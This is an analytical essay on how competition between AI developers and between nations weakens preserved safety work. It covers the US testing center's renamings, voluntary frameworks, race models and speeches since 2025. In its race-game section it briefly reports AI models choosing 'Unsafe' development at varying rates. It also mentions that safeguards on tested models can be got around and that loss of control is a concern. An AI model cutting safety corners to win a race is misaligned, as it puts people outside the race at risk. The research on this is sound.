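# How Competitive Pressure Weakens AI Safety Work That Deregulation Left in Place

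## What deregulation left in place, and how it can still weaken

In January 2025, Donald Trump returned to the US presidency and revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The new administration wanted fewer rules and a lead over China, but it did not abolish all of the Biden administration's AI safety work. A small government office that tests new models survived under another name, and the White House included research on how AI systems fail in its own plan for winning the AI race. The large AI companies also still had published policies on dangerous capabilities.

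Activities like these, which find or reduce serious risk from AI systems, are safety functions. A safety function is formally preserved if it still exists in a law, a plan or a company policy, but it may not work. A company that stops to test a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, and officials may fear a similar loss to another country if they slow down a national industry. Competitive pressure is this expected loss from moving more slowly than a rival. It can weaken a safety function that no government has repealed, and the question is how far it has done so since 2025.

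### Red tape and safety constraints

People who want AI to develop quickly usually distinguish red tape from safety-critical constraints, and rarely oppose all constraints. Red tape takes time and money but removes little risk, as when two agencies require the same form. A safety-critical constraint also takes time and money, but it reveals or blocks something dangerous. For example, requiring a developer to check before release whether a model can help an amateur grow a pathogen causes a delay, but it produces knowledge that nobody would otherwise have.

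The administration drew roughly this line in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House recommended that agencies revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, but accepted that states may pass "prudent laws". Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had praised the scientists of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, at his confirmation hearing in January. Lutnick wanted for AI the kind of "light-touch model" that had worked in cybersecurity.

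Even with speed as the goal, the safety-critical part was kept largely because its defenders think it helps to win. In the Plan, the White House blamed the slow uptake of AI in fields such as healthcare on distrust, a complex regulatory landscape and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It also said that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense when lives are at stake. On this reasoning, good testing helps sell the product. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. She told Meyer that closing the government's testing office would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

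The argument is reasonable, but the sorting is hard because people waiting to ship can see a three-week test as a delay even when the person running it sees a safeguard. The Plan gives no criterion for "unnecessarily", so the budget office and the agencies must decide what counts. Even perfect sorting would settle only which functions to keep, not how many people carry them out or whether anybody acts on the results.

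### What the repeal removed

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, placed one binding requirement on AI companies. Developers training the largest models had to notify the government and share their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry. Executive Order 14148 revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later, the Trump administration issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its stated purpose was to keep American leadership in AI and free the technology from "ideological bias". According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the new order also started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and officials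 had to suspend or revise whatever did not fit its policy.

The repeal ended the compulsory reporting but, as Meyer pointed out, left the US AI Safety Institute in place. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST in late 2023 to write guidelines and test new models. The institute worked through agreements that companies signed voluntarily, and its testing remained after the repeal.

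### The testing center under a new name

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for it. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, help NIST with security guidelines and voluntary standards, and coordinate testing with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. Its sixth task was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which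 means the office that evaluates companies' products also argues those companies' case before foreign regulators.

The word "safety" does not appear in the six tasks, and neither does the risk that a model might escape its developer's control, although the wording does not rule out testing for that risk.

Observers read the change differently. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since it promised both that national security standards would apply and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The text supports both readings,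 because the testing work continued but the stated reason for it changed.

The center was renamed again in fall 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center's written mandate has hardly changed in eighteen months. The tasks listed on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

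### The safety items of the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the first renaming, the White House gave the center much more to do. In its section on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, AGORA's copy of the Plan recommends that the center lead evaluations of these models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers for this work. The White House justified this on competitive grounds, reasoning that because America leads, the dangers of American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

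Another section covers evaluation in general. NIST and the center were to publish guidelines to help agencies test AI systems for their own missions, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation were to pay for testbeds.

The White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. The program would cover interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness (withstanding inputs that attackers design to make a system fail). The White House also proposed incident-response measures so that emergency teams know what to do when an AI system breaks down.

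The Plan's biosecurity section is its strictest. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". No item on frontier models is as strict. The Plan would not require developers to submit a model for testing or to wait for the result.

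It also came without a budget. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work that the Plan gave to the Commerce Department. The group was proposing a new laboratory, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Still, carrying out a recommendation to test every important model is expensive.

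### The voluntary layer

Most other safety functions depend on companies' promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries went further, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

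A frontier safety framework is the company's own document for carrying this out. It names dangerous capabilities, describes how the company will test for them, and links each one to the safeguards that must be ready. Some frameworks have also contained a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not ready in time. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that had followed by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, so the frameworks are no longer voluntary everywhere.

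The newest addition is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and it too is voluntary. When no law enforces such a promise, a company that breaks it risks its reputation and perhaps invites regulation, but it could lose market share by keeping the promise while its rivals do not.

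### Weakening without repeal

Indirect erosion is the weakening of a safety function that nobody has repealed. It can happen through changes in funding and staffing, departures, official rhetoric, and loosened pledges.

Lack of money is the most visible way safety work weakens, and it can happen without a budget cut. A testing office with a flat budget falls behind if models become more numerous and harder to test. The work also suffers when experienced testers leave. They know things they never wrote down, such as which tests an unsafe model can pass, and a replacement may need a year to learn them. The people with the best offers elsewhere also tend to leave first.

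Rhetoric may weaken safety work without changing any rule. When a senior official treats safety as an obstacle, as Vice President JD Vance did at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, civil servants may infer which findings their superiors would welcome, and companies may infer that skipping a voluntary test will have few consequences. This effect is the hardest to trace because people seldom record decisions not to pursue a concern.

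A company can weaken its pledges by rewriting its policy while keeping it on its website. It can change "will" to "aims to", or add a competitor clause, which makes its safeguards depend on what rival developers do.

### Four tests of whether a function is real

The existence of an office or policy shows little about whether it works, so it helps to ask four questions about each one. Does it have a mandate, meaning a clear job assigned by someone with authority? Does it have the capacity to do that job, including enough people, money, time and access? Is it independent of those it judges and of anyone who wants a particular answer? Do its findings have an effect, so that a bad result can change or stop a release?

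A hypothetical testing office has 20 testers, each working 1,600 hours a year, and receives ten models a year. Then half the testers leave and the number of models arriving each year doubles, but the law that set up the office does not change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 20 | 10 |
| Testing hours per year | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Models per year | 10 | 20 |
| Hours per model | 3,200 | 800 |
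| Hours per model left after 600 hours of setup | 2,600 | 200 |

With half the hours and twice as many models, the office can give each model only a quarter of the time it did before. The loss may be greater for open-ended probing, where testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. If every model needs 600 hours of setup and routine checks, the time left for probing falls to a thirteenth of what it was. But the office now issues 20 reports a year instead of ten, so an annual review that counted reports would show growth.

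In May 2026 NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is good evidence that the center has a working mandate and access to models, but it doesn't establish the center's capacity without some idea of the staff and hours behind each evaluation. Hours are also a rough measure, since automated testing can increase how much gets done in each one.

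The same change can also improve the result on one of the four tests and worsen it on another. In November 2026, two former officials said the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that politics would alter or mute the center's findings, while others expected it to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, in which case the center would gain capacity but lose independence.

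### What else could explain a weaker function

If a safety function fails one of these tests, competition is one of several possible causes. Four others come up often enough that any claim about racing has to address them.

General budget cutting is the simplest alternative explanation to competition. In February 2025 Meyer relayed reports of a plan to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, targeting probationary employees. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new, so a rule unrelated to AI would have hit it hardest. The same rule threatened the NIST staff who ran subsidies for American chip factories, whom a government concerned only with the race with China would be unlikely to cut first. If AI testing shrinks no faster than comparable work in other fields, competition explains little of the loss.

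Partisan conflict could produce similar results. Executive Order 14148 revoked dozens of Biden's orders, most of which had little to do with AI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the center, then picked someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military use of its models. The department said only that it had moved in a different direction, so a link to the dispute is plausible but unproven.

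National-security secrecy matters most when the main evidence about safety work is a lack of published results. The administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). It finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Under these conditions, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a testing program is thriving or has ended, because missing reports show only that publication stopped.

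Companies and agencies also revise rules that worked badly. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it argued in part that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards. Williams and Freund came to think that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. But Anthropic's main argument was that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not, so a revision can be both an honest correction and a response to competition. One way to tell which motive led to a change is to ask whether the company would have dropped the rule if it had no rivals. If so, the rule was probably a bad one; otherwise, competition caused the change.

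## Models of racing developers and what they predict for safety

Researchers can use a mathematical model to compare how the same company would behave with and without rivals, which nobody can observe in practice. They have built such models of AI races since at least 2013, and lately they have also had people and AI systems play races as games. In most of the models, competition leads developers to drop precautions they would take if they were alone. How far they cut back depends on how close the race is, how much the losers mind losing, and who bears the harm when something goes wrong.

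### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the losers' precautions don't affect the probability of disaster, because the model considers only the first AI.

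Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, while at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, since it would give up nothing it cares about by taking precautions.

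Now take two teams that know each other's capability. If the leader picks safety level s, the follower can overtake only by going slightly below s − lead. Its own AI would then work with a probability of almost s − lead, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's win, or s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

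s(1 − e) ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying in front, so it chooses s = min(1, lead/e), the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for teams with public information.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | None |

The leader in the middle row can't be more careful than s = 0.4 because the follower would then gain by overtaking. If the leader chose s = 0.7, for example, the follower could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.35. At s = 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. In the last row, 0.6/0.5 is more than 1, so the leader can take every precaution.

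In this model, the threat of being overtaken is enough to make the leader cut its precautions, even though the follower never overtakes it. A company could therefore weaken its safety work under competitive pressure without ever losing first place. Enmity matters as much as the lead does. An official who describes a Chinese victory in AI as a national catastrophe is in effect claiming that enmity (e) is high, and the leader will accept more risk if it believes this.

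The derivation proves only that, if its assumptions hold, teams that dislike disasters can still run a large risk of one. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured e or the lead for OpenAI or Anthropic in the model's units.

### More teams and more information

The size of the lead varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over random capabilities between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains that firms then probably have to sacrifice a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety. When µ is close to 0, the only stable outcome is that nobody takes any precautions.

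With µ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough. More teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

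Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information is usually less risky than private information, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which a small advantage in performance nearly decides who wins. Armstrong's race is an extreme case of this kind, because the highest score always wins, so the two results are compatible. They don't settle whether publishing reports on leading models' capabilities, which the US testing center reportedly had to stop, makes a race safer.

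*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI here means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off and would each prefer that nobody reached it.

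### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, a longer lead never makes the winner less safe, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), it sometimes can. Their model has two states that gradually learn to handle a dangerous technology. In each period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology it has. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

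A state that is far behind gives up, since it could hardly win even by cutting corners. When enmity is high, meaning that a state hates the idea of losing, one that is less far behind may deploy a version it doesn't yet understand because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the overall risk falls. When enmity is moderate, the laggard doesn't take that risk until it has drawn level, so a close race is more dangerous.

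The two models differ because the top score always wins in Armstrong's, whereas a trailing developer in Stafford's has some chance of success whenever it deploys. AI companies seem closer to Stafford's case in this respect, since a weaker developer can still have a breakthrough or a hit product. If so, the developer most tempted to cut corners may be a capable company in second or third place.

Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% risk of disaster per attempt, both states always deploy it. If the risk is above about 20%, both may be content to wait, and they use a weaker version if they draw level. A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Large safety improvements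 still help, and so does reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

### When competition rewards safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make a drug company bear much of the cost of a failure. If these forces are strong enough, competition can produce a race to the top, in which companies try to outdo each other on safety.

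Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a company and its rival each choose between developing carefully and cutting corners, and that the company's payoffs are as follows (the rival's are the mirror image):

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 5 | 1 |

Cutting corners earns the company 1 more whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore cut corners and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both were careful. Suppose buyers can recognize the less careful product, so a company that cuts corners alone earns 3 instead of 5. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + (1 − p) from cutting corners. Being careful is then the better choice if p is above one half. If an accident would also discredit the whole industry, so that two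 careless companies get 0 instead of 1, being careful is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will be careful too. Liability also favors careful development because it lowers the payoff from cutting corners whatever the rival does.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favor cooperation of this kind: companies trust that others will be careful, expect large gains if everybody is careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by being careless alone, and expect heavy losses if everybody is careless. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it was worried about the loss from being careful alone, which is the 0 in the top right of the table.

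*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but buyers may notice that a developer is unsafe, after which nobody adopts its products. If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. A one-in-six chance of being noticed cancels this gain, leaving aside the direct cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first. Even fairly inattentive buyers could therefore keep companies careful if the prize isn't too large.

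Buyers of AI probably can't play this part for the most serious risks. A business may switch suppliers if a coding assistant deletes its files, but it won't notice that the same model could help somebody grow a pathogen, and most of the victims would not be customers. Askell and colleagues point out that even developers may misjudge how risky their systems are. They add that the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what a company can pay, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Regulation could fill the gap, but the repeal of Biden's order removed the federal duty to report test results. The case for a race to the top is therefore much stronger for everyday reliability than for catastrophic misuse.

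The race-to-the-bottom argument has weak points too. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may be worth little in AI, because followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of a race believe. If so, the table's payoff of 5 for being the only one to cut corners is too high for countries, and a government that held back might be serving its own interests.

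### People and AI agents in race games

Teams in a model follow their payoffs, but people may be more cautious or more spiteful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Sessions usually had eight to twelve players, in teams representing the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects without knowing the others' choices, and they could keep their own moves secret. If a team deployed the most advanced AI, a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

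When research was public in these games, the companies almost always began to race. They told governments that safety was important, but often put off safety work until the end of the game or tried to get governments to pay for it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, they often broke the agreement in secret. Some governments took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. In a real government, this could leave a policy in place with nobody attending to it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

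The refusal to wait is the most striking finding, but the study is weak evidence about real companies. It draws on the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened, which makes it less surprising that companies raced. Players also faced no real consequences if the game ended badly.

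In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people in a more controlled test. Each participant played a company racing against one other. A Safe choice moved the company one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more points that round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but might lose everything. That risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

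Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 points each at the 10% maximum but about 7 at the 90% maximum. Many people in the 90% group still chose Unsafe.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Unsafe choices were about as common at the 60% maximum as at 90%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but in the fullest analyses this link was statistically significant only when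 the researchers also accounted for first-round choices. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many of the Unsafe choices came from competition. A comparison group developing alone, with the same risks and rewards, would have helped to measure this.

AI agents have since played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect, whereas Armstrong's model with public information predicts more risk with every extra team.

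The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but the pattern reversed when the prompt gave the company's executive a large appetite for risk. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may well do better, but a choice in the game is not good evidence of strategy unless the model can follow the race. The results are even weaker evidence of how companies run by people would behave.

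### Does safety cost speed?

Models and games can identify a mechanism and the conditions under which it works, but not whether it is operating at a particular company now, or how strongly. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer relaxed a safeguard soon after a rival caught up, while developers with a comfortable lead kept theirs.

These models also depend on the assumption that precautions slow a developer down. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, defines safe developers as both slower and more expensive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that building AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier". In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the rules set the advantage of skipping precautions at half a step per round. None of the models or games bases the slowdown on measurements at a real developer.

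The assumption is plausible in a weaker form. Askell and colleagues note that safety work may speed up development somewhat, but the argument still holds if the same money and staff would speed it up more elsewhere. That is probably true of a biologist who spends months checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is less clear for work that makes a model follow instructions reliably, since customers want that and a company that neglects it may have to fix the product later.

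The risk also depends on how long the precautions take. Armstrong's model expresses a lead as a fraction of the total advantage from dropping every precaution. Suppose all the precautions together take ten weeks and the leader is two weeks ahead. Its lead is then 0.2, and with e = 1 the chance of disaster is 80%. If the same precautions took four weeks, the lead would be 0.5 and the chance of disaster 50%. If they took only two weeks, the leader could complete all of them and still win. Faster testing would therefore reduce the risk even if the companies competed as hard as before. An understaffed testing office raises it, because a queue for tests makes every precaution take longer.

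How much safety work delays a release also depends on when it happens. A three-week test may cause no delay if it runs while engineers are preparing the launch, but it adds three weeks if it starts when everything else is ready. A pause commitment can cause a much longer delay, since it may hold back a finished model until the safeguards are ready. If competition is what weakens safety work, developers are likely to drop pause commitments and long pre-release tests first, and to keep or even expand the work that customers pay for.

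## Speeches: how officials have talked about AI safety since the 2025 Paris summit

How officials talk about losing matters if developers take more risks when they think a rival's victory would be a disaster. Since early 2025, senior American officials have often justified their AI policy by saying the US must stay ahead of China, an argument called race framing. Their remarks about safety have varied much more, from mockery to cautious acceptance. Speeches are good evidence of what officials want to be seen to value and how they defend their choices in public, but poor evidence of what testing offices do.

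### Vance in Paris

On February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He promised to keep American AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure that workers benefited.

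Vance's best-known line comes about halfway through the speech, in a passage on electricity. He had just complained that friendly countries were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he continued, but by building power plants and chip factories. In context, he was criticizing European energy policy more than the testing of models. But he could have made that point without mentioning safety, since a country can test models and build power plants at the same time, with biologists and programmers doing the testing and other people doing the building.

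Vance also said that the companies demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often market leaders. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a fair question, because compliance costs weigh more on small companies, as Vance said of the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. But it concerns the motives of people who warn of a danger, not whether the danger is real. Not all incumbents were asking for rules at the time, either. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also at the summit, said Europeans "don't have to regulate more".

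Near the end, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones, and that countries holding themselves back on AI would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. This is a strong form of race framing because it presents caution as the greater danger. Vance added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Earlier he had promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people", but he did not mention testing American models.

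Vance kept to this line afterwards. In March 2025 he said "Yes, there are risks" before calling for optimism, Larreal reports in *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*. In July, at the event presenting the administration's AI Action Plan, he warned that Americans might "regulate ourselves to death", according to Fortune (2025).

### Defenders and critics of the speech

Free-market and business groups welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based" and said that earlier summits had given a platform to groups that wanted to slow or pause AI. It also argued that if heavy regulation ruined Western technology companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm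 shift". The Chamber wanted risk-based AI rules that relied mainly on existing laws.

Critics were more worried about international cooperation on safety, which had begun at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says safety researchers had expected the Paris meeting to have other priorities but still to respect the process begun at Bletchley. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A government can reject a law like the EU's AI Act and still pay scientists to test models, and neither R Street nor the Chamber argued against such tests.

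Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote work with Askell on cooperation between developers, had a mixed reaction. In *Emergency blog post*, he said he shared some of Vance's concerns about bureaucracy and industry capturing its regulators. He also thought Vance's remark about safety concerns was in some respects stronger than the leaked draft of the summit's statement, because Vance at least acknowledged a real problem.

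European leaders were also moving toward lighter rules. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape. Her promise was so close to Vance's position that the headline on Adamson and Madhani's story combined it with his words. DW reported that French President Emmanuel Macron also wanted less red tape, although he defended regulation as a source of trust.

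### The declaration that Britain and America didn't sign

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed it. The United States and Britain refused.

The reported reasons for Britain and America's refusals to sign the Paris declaration don't suggest a joint retreat from safety. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. By this account, Britain found the declaration too weak. Downing Street denied that Britain was following America's lead, according to BusinessCloud. The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no official reason, but CSIS relays reports that it disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism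 and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

The declaration said little about dangerous capabilities. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the priorities include narrowing digital divides and progress toward the UN's development goals, and "safe" is one adjective in a list with "human rights based" and "ethical". A government that cared a great deal about catastrophic risk could have had good reasons not to sign. Others thought Britain had made a mistake, including the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which published *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

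### Summit titles

Britain called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. The next three were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. Public radio reporter Shivaram (2025) presented Vance's speech as part of a series of summits that was becoming "less and less about safety".

The titles support that description, but they don't show that the Trump administration caused the change. The Seoul summit dropped "Safety" from its title eight months before Trump returned to office, and France chose "Action" while Biden was still president. In Seoul, sixteen companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, a more specific commitment than anything in the Paris declaration.

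### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Richards cited this as a sign that other countries were moving in the same direction as Vance. The timing and some of the content fit that reading. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, two subjects Vance had raised in Paris.

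Kyle's view of catastrophic risk was far from Vance's. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that countries must avoid it "at all costs". He said attackers could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said his department was dealing with bias through other programs. The American center's six tasks, by contrast, don't mention loss of control.

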